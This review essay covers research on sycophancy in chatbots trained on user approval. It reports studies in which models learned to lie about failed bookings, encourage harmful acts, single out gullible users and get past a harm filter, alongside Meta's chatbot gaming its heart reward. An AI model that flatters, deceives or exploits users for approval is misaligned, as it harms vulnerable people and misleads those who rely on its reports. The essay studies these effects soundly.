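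A small change in the balance between reward signals can make a model more agreeable, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose, for illustration, that agreeing with a user's mistake scored 1 point lower than correcting it on OpenAI's primary signal, but 2 points higher on users' ratings. If the primary signal had 80% of the weight, agreement would score 0.4 points lower overall, and training at a strength of 1 would reduce its frequency from 30% to 22%. If the primary signal had only 60% of the weight, agreement would score 0.2 points higher overall, and the same training would increase its frequency from 30% to 34%.

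OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before release. The model generally did well on automated tests of its abilities and behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were studying emotional reliance and mirroring, but that work wasn't yet part of the release process. Safety tests that could block a launch focused on deliberate misuse.

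The company also let a small number of users try the update, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The trial had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI had rewarded the model partly for pleasing users, then judged the result partly by whether users were pleased, so a model that had learned to flatter would do well in both. A larger or longer trial of the same kind might have made the company more confident without exposing the flattery.

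OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night, to limit the damage, it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI published its first explanation on 29 April, describing the model's answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

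OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when its metrics looked good. It also said it had realised how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus.

The episode supports the critics on an important point, because OpenAI itself thinks that training on users' ratings probably made its model more sycophantic. But OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published a comparison that isolates the effect of the ratings. It also attributes the problem partly to weakening a reward that had limited sycophancy, which supports the mainstream reply.

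### Agreement from other sources

Preference training can't be the only cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning, before the reward model had affected it. They infer that pretraining and training on example answers probably contributed. The sycophancy could come from polite internet text or from the example answers, some of which OpenAI says are written by existing models. A new model could then become sycophantic by imitating an older model's answers, even if it was never trained on preference comparisons.

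Preference training may still be partly responsible for sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues point out that if Claude 2's reward model had strongly penalised sycophancy, reinforcement learning should have removed it, but the model remained sycophantic. A developer who uses preference training to correct a model's faults can reasonably be criticised for leaving sycophancy in place, even if it began elsewhere. To measure how much each stage contributes, researchers would need to train copies of the same model with and without that stage. The public before-and-after comparison that Shapira and colleagues used comes close to this for reinforcement learning, but it covers only one small model.

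Agreement can also increase after training. Many assistants now store information about their users and add it to the prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a message from an invented user, with or without a one-paragraph description of that user before it. The description raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of someone else had little effect, so the models were responding to the match between the person and the message, not just to a longer prompt.

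OpenAI had similarly reported in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. Reading a user's profile doesn't retrain the model, so a developer could remove all flattery from its preference data and still see agreement rise after turning on memory. Earlier training may have made models this responsive to profiles, but an experiment that changes only the prompt can't show which stage of training was responsible.

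## Does training on users' approval make models exploit them?

Critics claim that training for approval teaches models to find and exploit weaknesses in people's judgement. This is a stronger claim than that models agree too readily with everyone, which leads to bad advice but doesn't exploit anyone in particular. The most direct test would be to train a model on vulnerable people's ratings and see whether it harmed them. That would be hard to justify, so the main experiment used simulated users.

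### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a model on ratings from users simulated by other language models. They chose four settings where they expected problems.

| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants approval for something harmful, such as drinking or theft | Encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
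| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim to have booked it, or talk the user out of going |
| Advice | Can't decide whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the dangers and nudge the user towards it |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Another model wrote about 128,000 opening situations for these settings. The model in training, Llama 3 8B, replied to a sample of them, and the simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down. They trained the model on both groups using Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which needs only answers marked good or bad, not comparisons between two answers. They then collected new conversations with the retrained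 model and repeated the process.

Llama 3 8B had already received safety training, and its answers were mostly sensible at first, although it tended to agree with users about politics. Within a few rounds of training on users' approval, it was behaving harmfully in all four settings. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards said she was thinking of taking medicine from work and selling it to buy more cards. The trained model called her plan "a clever one" and suggested how to keep anyone from noticing.

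The pharmacist had asked for permission, so this reply is an extreme form of sycophancy. The false booking is a clearer case of exploitation. The user rates the reply highly only because they can't see that the booking failed, and the model learned to take advantage of that.

### Singling out gullible users

Many people in therapy would rather hear a hard truth than be encouraged to steal, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users. Most were independent and rewarded sound advice, while the rest were gullible or over-reliant on the chatbot and rewarded encouragement. A short description of each user, like the notes an assistant with memory might keep, contained hints about which kind they were.

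The model learned to give harmful replies to the gullible users and appropriate ones to nearly everyone else, even when only 2% of users were gullible. This can earn a higher average rating than treating everyone the same. Suppose gullible users rate harmful replies 9 and appropriate replies 5, while other users rate them 2 and 8. If 2% of users are gullible, a model averages 7.94 by always giving appropriate replies, 2.14 by always giving harmful ones, and 8.02 by giving harmful replies only to gullible users.

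The gain of 0.08 would be easy to miss in a developer's overall statistics. But for each gullible user, the harmful reply scores 4 points higher than the sensible one, so training favours the harmful reply wherever the model can recognise these users. If the model were unsure about a user, the harmful reply would, with these ratings, score better on average once the chance that the user was gullible passed 60%.

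The model could learn which users to exploit from a clue unrelated to their character. In one version of the experiment, the descriptions of users differed only in favourite colour, and the model learned to exploit people who liked red. In another, half the users were gullible but the descriptions didn't show which, so the model had to judge from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gullible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

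Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out private reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model nearly always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good, and quite often expressed a willingness to deceive them. This looks like the intent that some definitions of manipulation require. However, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from it.

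### Safety data and filters

The researchers tried two ways of preventing the harm. They first mixed standard safety examples into every round of training. This had little effect on the therapy model's harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests were poor at detecting the problem, since the therapy model scored about the same on them before and after training with 2% gullible users.

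They then had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions worked reliably. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to filter out, because a friend might say the same thing in good faith.

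In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations. The model still became harmful, apparently by learning from borderline replies that the filter let through. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was a small model even in 2024, and a better one might have done more. But a filter that detects bad behaviour in the data may not prevent a model from learning it.

### How realistic were the users?

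All these results depend on ratings that the researchers designed. The booking tool always failed, and in the advice setting, users who took the risk had a good experience and then rated more generously. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of this are unrealistic. They set out to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to measure how often it would, and they argue that a small minority of real users who reward harmful replies would be enough to produce it.

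That is plausible, but real ratings are much rarer and noisier than the simulated ones, which could make it harder for a model to learn about a small group. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and the model was no more harmful. The basic result also held for Google's Gemma 2 models, up to 27 billion parameters.

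As evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and others, which found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead the people judging their answers to factual and coding questions. Those judges were annotators. A model normally knows nothing about its annotators, so it could learn only tricks that work on most people. A model that learns from its own users can adapt to each of them, so Williams and colleagues expect user feedback to be easier to exploit.

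*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found similar results in other settings, where models optimised to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users became less honest. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. This supports the claim that optimising for approval can erode honesty, but it doesn't replicate the targeting, because these models addressed audiences rather than advising one person at a time.

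### What real users rewarded

Meta has tested training on approval with real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the "Love Reaction", a heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive a heart, then combined its score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They gave the heart score a weight of 0.1 in one version of the chatbot and 0.3 in another, and compared both with a version trained without it.

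The heavier weight increased Love Reactions (hearts) by 28%, from roughly 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. The replies became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The helpfulness score fell by 4% with the lighter weight and 16% with the heavier one, and safety scores also fell, although Han and colleagues describe both helpfulness and safety as maintained.

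The chatbot also began saying goodbye too often. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the reward model had learned to favour farewells. With the heavier weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. When one user typed gibberish, the chatbot said goodbye repeatedly. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This behaviour exploits a flaw in the rating system more than a weakness in the user, and it is the opposite of companion apps' attempts to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye.

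In a finding closer to those from the simulated therapy sessions, the reward model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request. Han and colleagues tried to filter this bias out of the data with little success, and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it. Without that reward, training would have pushed the chatbot towards agreeing to requests it should refuse.

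### Does a warmer tone do harm by itself?

Training a language model to be warmer can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite the replies from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

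The warm models made more mistakes on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. On questions with nothing personal added, their error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. In one example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026), a warm model treated as possible the hoax that coughing can stop a heart attack, calling coughing "an interesting response".

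The gap between the warm models and the originals grew to 11.9 points when users mentioned feeling sad and shrank to 5.2 when they expressed admiration for the model. Anger made no significant difference. When users stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when users also expressed an emotion. So the warm models were least reliable with people who were both upset and mistaken, although their training hadn't rewarded them for taking advantage of anyone.

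To check that retraining hadn't simply damaged the models, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. Most of the warm models also kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The warm models gave shorter replies, but this explained little of the gap in errors between them and the originals.

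It is less certain that warmth alone was responsible. The rewriting instructions in the 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* called for "extremely warm" messages from someone's "closest and most supportive friend", with reassurance and validation of the user's feelings. A model trained to validate feelings may also validate beliefs, and a gentler kind of warmth might not have this effect. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

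This study also used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, not preference training. Nobody compared or rated the warm replies, so the study can't show that preference training causes these errors. It does suggest that if users' ratings make a chatbot warmer, as they did at Meta, the warmth might make it less accurate, even though no user wanted wrong answers. Neither study tests both steps together.

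### The method or the signal?

Some people who worry about these results blame the goal a company chose to reward, whether ratings, retention or subscriptions, rather than the practice of learning from preferences. The earlier example of a model trained to bring people back illustrates their view.

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research, which runs a companion app, openly optimized its chatbot for engagement. The company trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would keep the user talking. The chatbot then generated several candidate replies to each message and sent the one the reward model scored highest (best-of-N sampling). In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this lengthened conversations by up to 70% and increased the share of users who came back by more than 30%.

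Researchers at Chai assumed that people who kept talking were enjoying themselves, so they didn't need to ask users which reply they preferred. They measured success by conversation length, return visits, star ratings and how often users asked for a different reply. These measures can't show whether users were enjoying themselves or were unable to stop.

The contrast with Meta supports the view that the training signal is to blame. Both companies trained a reward model on what users did. Meta rewarded heart reactions and got a chatbot that ended conversations too soon, while Chai rewarded further messages and got longer conversations. The apps, models and users differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but each result follows from what the company rewarded. Williams and colleagues also tried a different training method on the same simulated ratings. Training was slower and less reliable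 but led to similar behaviour, which suggests that the ratings mattered more than the algorithm.

A better signal doesn't remove the problem, though. The companies in these examples wanted satisfied users, and Meta never intended to reward farewells. Any rating by people with limited time and information has flaws, and models learn to exploit ones that nobody anticipated. Wen's study found such flaws in annotators' judgements too. How strongly a company optimises for the signal also matters, since Meta saw the repeated goodbyes only with the heavier weight. A company can therefore be at fault for choosing an easily exploited signal or for training too hard on a reasonable one.

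This is difficult to apply to the largest assistants because their developers say little about the signals they train on. OpenAI has pledged not to optimise for time on site that doesn't benefit the user, and has said it used thumbs ratings in the GPT-4o update it withdrew. A company could keep that pledge and still, by training on ratings, reward some of the same behaviour that optimising for time on site would. At Meta, new users who gave more thumbs-up ratings on their first day were also more likely to be active a week or two later. Han and colleagues chose the heart partly because its link with retention was even stronger. These are correlations, and people may return to a chatbot because it is useful, but a company that trains on approval can't assume it isn't also training for engagement.

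### Have deployed assistants learned to exploit people?

Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful happened on some of the few platforms known to optimise for user feedback. They think Chai's engagement training could have contributed to one of these cases. A few cases can't show that such training caused the harm, and companion apps may attract more vulnerable people in the first place. In De Freitas's tests, five companion apps gave manipulative replies when users said goodbye, and Chai did so least often, although it may have changed its methods by the time of the tests.

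Researchers can now measure manipulation in finished models more directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which extends tests that Google reported for Gemini 3 Pro, studied people in the United States, Britain and India as they discussed public policy, finance and health with a model. It measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions changed. Measuring these separately is useful because manipulative tactics can fail. Like the studies of companion apps, though, this study can't show how training contributed to the results.

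Laboratory experiments show that fairly small models will learn to exploit simulated users whose ratings reward it, and can learn to target only a small minority of them. Meta's trial shows that training on real users' reactions can change a chatbot's tone and make it less helpful. Neither shows that an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude has learned to single out vulnerable people, but ordinary tests might well miss this behaviour because they average over users or leave out the cues that trigger it. A developer could check for it by giving a model the same request from otherwise similar users, some gullible and some independent, before and after adding user ratings to the rewards.

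## Does an agreeable model change how people judge and act?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested whether people ignore flattery from chatbots. They measured how often chatbots take the user's side, then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in total to see how this support affects people in a conflict with someone.

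### How often models take the user's side

Most earlier tests of sycophancy measured agreement with factual claims. Cheng and colleagues studied what they call social sycophancy, which is affirming a user's actions, perspective or self-image. A chatbot can do this while disagreeing with what the user wrote, for example by replying "You did what's right for you" to someone who writes "I think I did something wrong".

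The researchers gave 11 models three sets of prompts. The first contained requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. The second contained posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who is at fault. The researchers used only posts where readers had blamed the person who wrote the post. The third contained statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document.

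| Prompts | Number | People affirmed the action | Models affirmed it, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
| Forum posts | 2,000 | 0%, because of how the posts were chosen | 51% |
| Harmful acts | 6,560 | Not measured | 47% |

In one of the forum posts, the author had hung bags of rubbish on a branch because the park had no bins. Readers blamed the author, but GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

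The study's headline finding is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, but the 49 is a difference in percentage points. Scientific American, in *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, also reported that a model is "49 percent more likely" to do so. Models affirmed 87% of the requests for advice, more than twice the human rate of 39%. A rate 49% higher than the human one would be about 58%. The 49 appears to be the average of the differences for the requests for advice (48), the forum posts (51) and the harmful acts (47). This average is hard to interpret, because nobody collected human replies to the harmful acts and the human rate of 0% on the forum posts follows from the choice of posts. The comparison on requests for advice is more informative.

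Even that comparison leaves out most of the replies. The rates cover only replies that GPT-4o classified as explicitly affirming or explicitly not affirming the user's action. The researchers set aside replies that were neutral or affirmed it only by implication, which made up 69% of the human answers and between 57% and 86% of each model's, according to the full counts in a 2025 preprint of the study. If all replies count, the models still explicitly affirmed the action about twice as often as people did (about 25% of cases compared with 12%), but the gap shrinks from 48 points to 13, and two of the smaller models affirmed users about as rarely as people did.

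The rates for harmful acts also varied by model, from 22% for a Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek-V3, with Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 29%. The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025, so the figures don't describe current assistants.

### Imagined conflicts and real ones

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum where readers had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. In one, a man tells relatives at his brother's Christmas gathering that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Each participant read a reply that either supported the poster or sided with the forum's readers, then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

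In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. The chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Both versions were instructed to be polite and empathic.

The table gives regression estimates of how much higher or lower people scored with the supportive reply or chatbot than with the critical one. Trust was scored from 0 to 7, and everything else from 1 to 7.

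| Measure | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to apologise or repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
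| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

The effects were smaller in the live conversations, which are the most relevant to real use. People who had talked to the critical chatbot rated themselves at about 4.1 for being in the right, close to the middle of the scale, compared with about 5.1 for those who had talked to the supportive one. Willingness to repair the relationship averaged about 4.7 in the critical group and 4.2 in the supportive group. This measure combined three questions about whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. People probably have firmer views about their own conflicts than about a stranger's, which could explain why the chatbot moved them less.

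The supportive chatbot brought up the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, according to the preprint. This may partly explain why people were less inclined to apologise. If the man who was furious with his brother hears only about his own grievance, he has little reason to wonder why the brother hasn't paid.

A warm tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. The change in people's views came from the reply's verdict and apparently not from its friendliness, which matters for the criticism of emotional mirroring. Participants who thought a person wrote the reply trusted it more than those who thought an AI did, but it influenced both groups about equally.

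People didn't seem to notice that the supportive chatbot was biased. In their written impressions after the live chat, 7% of those who had used the supportive version called it objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for the critical version, which was not a significant difference. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that users mistake agreement for a neutral opinion. But few people in either group mentioned objectivity at all, so this is weak evidence that they found the two equally objective. The experiment that varied the source asked about objectivity directly, and the supportive reply had a stronger effect on people who rated the adviser as more objective. But participants formed that opinion themselves, and those who already felt in the right may have been quicker to call a supportive reply objective.

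### Does this amount to harm and dependence?

Cheng and colleagues compared a supportive chatbot with one that condemned the user, but not with a neutral one. The one-point gap between the two could mean that support made people more self-righteous, that criticism made them more contrite, or both. The researchers acknowledge this, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. They also had no group that thought about the conflict without a chatbot, so their suggestion that flattery might leave people worse off than if they had never asked for advice is a conjecture.

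It is also unclear who was right in the live conversations. In the imagined conflicts, the forum's readers had blamed the person asking, so feeling more in the right was a mistake by at least that standard. For the live chat, the researchers deliberately looked for minor, morally ambiguous conflicts, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party. Some of those participants may have had nothing to apologise for, in which case the critical chatbot misled them.

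The experiments measured intentions, and people who say they should apologise don't always do it. The closest they came to measuring behaviour was the message participants wrote in the imagined conflicts. In it, 75% of people who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a supportive one. The difference is large, but participants were writing to someone who didn't exist, and the instructions asked them to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong. The summary of a commentary in the same issue, *In defense of social friction* (2026) by the psychologist Anat Perry, nevertheless states that sycophantic AI distorts "social judgments and behaviors".

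The word "dependence" in the title is a bigger overstatement. It refers to trust in the chatbot and a stated intention to use it again, both measured after a single exchange. People also trust a good doctor and plan to go back, so neither measure shows that anyone found it hard to stop using the chatbot or no longer benefited from it. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a later review, repeats the overstatement by listing increased dependence among the study's findings.

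Cheng told Stanford's news service (2026) that she worries people will lose the skills to deal with difficult social situations. Studies of a single conversation can't show whether this happens, but researchers have begun to study longer use in a three-week trial that includes a group without AI. Some evidence suggests that chatbots can have lasting effects on moral judgement. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and the change in their judgements was still there two weeks later. Because that chatbot argued for a position instead of agreeing with the user, the result may not apply to agreeable models.

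### Which people should a chatbot be compared with?

In July 2026, *Science* published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter about the study by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University. Meng accepts that the experiments show a causal effect but questions the human baseline, because highly rated comments from strangers on a forum may differ from what people hear in ordinary life, where friends and relatives also flatter each other. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's further point that reducing sycophancy could make a chatbot seem less empathetic and less useful.

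In a reply printed with the letter, Cheng and colleagues argued that the right baseline depends on the chatbot's role, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, and expect a different amount of agreement from each. They had used people with no stake in the conflict as their baseline because users often see chatbots as neutral. The result also held when they used the judgements of paid crowd workers instead of the forum's. They left open whether close friends would agree with the user more or less than strangers do.

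Meng's objection to the 39% figure is a good one, because the man's best friend might well take his side against his brother. It applies less to the experiments, which compare two chatbots and need no human baseline. Showing a model both sides of the same conflict also avoids the problem, because telling both people they are right is poor advice, however common flattery is among friends. *When the market asks no price* reports that models affirmed both sides in 48% of moral conflicts in a test called ELEPHANT.

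### Later experiments

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the live conversation with 2,610 people, all of whom talked to the supportive chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. For one group, the banner added that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being. Both warnings slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their intention to return to it, but neither significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

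People can evidently trust a flattering chatbot less and still be swayed by it. This complicates definitions of manipulation that require covertness, since the banner told users what the chatbot was doing. But some users may have assumed that the warning applied to other people. The results also can't rule out that the warning slightly reduced users' feeling of being in the right, by up to about 0.2 standard deviations. Because everyone had the supportive chatbot, the experiment couldn't test whether the original difference between supportive and critical chatbots replicates.

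The main contrary evidence comes from economics. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and where they thought the stock market would go. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or went straight to the decision.

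The study measured the gap between the final choices of people who initially leaned in opposite directions. Suppose those inclined to give little to a stranger give $2 on average, and those inclined to be generous give $5. If a chatbot encouraged everyone's first instinct, the $3 gap should grow.

The gap shrank by 0.22 standard deviations on average compared with no chat. It narrowed significantly in 10 of the 30 tasks and widened significantly in one. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but it apparently still raised enough points users hadn't considered to weaken that leaning. It also made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82% had expected the gap to grow.

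Conlon and Schwardmann also criticise Cheng's comparison for not showing how people would have judged the conflict without AI. But their own tasks are very different from a family conflict. Someone deciding how to split an investment isn't defending their character, and may be glad to hear a counterargument. In both studies, sycophancy pushed people towards their first instinct. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap between people less than the ordinary one did. For these economic decisions, though, useful information outweighed that push, and even the more sycophantic chatbot didn't leave people significantly further apart than no chat at all. Nobody has shown whether the same holds for people's own conflicts.

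Other results are mixed. Conlon and Schwardmann summarise a 2025 study by Steve Rathje and others in which standard models had no effect on political attitudes, but versions told to be sycophantic, or the opposite, sometimes did. They also cite work by Batista and Griffiths suggesting that AI can make people more likely to look only for evidence that supports their guess.

### Would training on these ratings make things worse?

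Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study rated the supportive replies 9–15% higher in quality and were more willing to return, even though those replies had made them less willing to repair a relationship. Cheng and colleagues argue that training on such ratings would reward these replies, and that a developer who tracked return visits would see no reason to correct them. They think this has "likely already" happened and that market forces alone are unlikely to fix it. Meng also attributes sycophancy to training on users' preferences, calling it a "predictable by-product".

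The ratings support the first step of this argument. An advantage of half a point out of seven is modest, but preference training can turn a small advantage into a strong tendency. The users who tried OpenAI's GPT-4o update before its release also seemed to like it. However, Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on their participants' ratings. They also compared the supportive chatbot with one that told people they had behaved unacceptably, so the ratings don't show that people would prefer flattery to an adviser who sympathised with them and also asked how the other person felt.

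People may also want only a limited amount of flattery. In the economic experiment, participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less keen to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already give users close to the amount of validation they like best. They also compared 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. If they are right, training on approval would keep models about as flattering as they are now, which may already be enough to do harm in personal conflicts.

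Defenders of mainstream alignment can accept most of this, since they regard a rating as evidence of what someone values, and these ratings are poor evidence. Participants gave them right after the chat, before the researchers told them that the chatbot's opinion had been assigned. In the warning-label experiment, people told about the flattery were slightly less inclined to return, by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations. Their informed preference was therefore somewhat closer to what the critics would want for them, but a developer who looked only at ratings from unwarned users would miss this difference.

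## Do warm models make people dependent on them?

People who talked to Cheng and colleagues' supportive chatbot were more inclined to use it again, but a single conversation can't show whether they would have found it hard to stop. Other researchers have followed chatbot users for weeks or months, and some have looked for signs that people keep wanting a chatbot after they stop enjoying it.

### Liking and wanting

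Questionnaires measure only parts of dependence, usually how sad people feel when they lose access to the chatbot, how much they feel they need it, and whether using it interferes with the rest of their lives. Hours of use are a poor substitute for questionnaires, since someone may work with a chatbot all day and never think about it at home.

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure people get from an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two normally go together, as when someone enjoys a café and goes back. In addiction, wanting can continue after liking fades, so a gambler may feel a strong urge to play long after the games have stopped being fun. If people enjoyed a chatbot less each week but wanted it more, that would be an early warning of dependence, although it wouldn't prove that they couldn't stop.

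The distinction matters for preference training because a rating mainly records whether someone liked a reply. It doesn't show how they would feel about losing the chatbot or whether they will be better off in a month.

### A trial of five levels of warmth

The largest experiment on this question is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). It tests some of the concerns raised in the earlier theoretical paper on socioaffective alignment, which Kirk also led. The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults, representative of the population in age, gender and race, to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

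Everyone used the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, but the researchers varied its relationship-seeking behaviour, which is conduct that invites a personal bond. Here it included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure and signs of personal interest. They controlled it with a steering vector. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a further list, $v$, on about 16,000 examples that paired a relationship-seeking reply with a distant one. They then added a multiple of it to the activations $a$ of one layer:

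$$a' = a + \lambda v$$

A positive $\lambda$ steers the model toward seeking a relationship with the user, and a negative $\lambda$ steers it toward avoiding one. The trial used five settings, from −1 to +1 in steps of 0.5, and each participant kept the same setting throughout. The researchers used steering rather than written instructions because users' requests can override instructions. In their tests, a request such as "talk to me like we're close friends" substantially changed how instructed models behaved but had almost no effect on steered models.

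The researchers also randomly assigned half the participants to discuss their feelings and personal lives and the other half to debate UK policy. Separately, they gave half the participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had one session, then answered questions a month later without using the chatbot in between.

The table compares people in the two warm settings with people in the two cold ones. Where the researchers measured an outcome repeatedly, the comparison uses the average over the trial. Differences are in points on a 0–100 scale, except for health, which is in standard deviations (SD).

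| What people reported | Warm settings minus cold settings |
|---|---|
| The chatbot was engaging | +7.4 |
| The chatbot was likeable | +5.4 |
| The chatbot was helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Relying on the chatbot's advice or wishing to consult it between sessions | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
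| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD (not significant) |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

The appeal of the warm settings faded. People rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings of the warm settings fell by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so each accounted for about half of the change.

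Sadness at the end of each week's conversations, which the researchers call separation distress, instead rose by about 2 points a week across all settings, and slightly faster with warmer ones. People also felt less connected to the chatbot and less understood by it as the weeks passed. Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement also fades in healthy human relationships, but the sense of mutual understanding normally grows.

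### Why early ratings mislead

Developers typically collect judgements of single replies or short conversations, when warmth has its greatest advantage. Kirk and colleagues therefore argue that the judgements used in training overstate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run. In their trial, the warm settings' lead in the first session was more than two and a half times their lead in the last.

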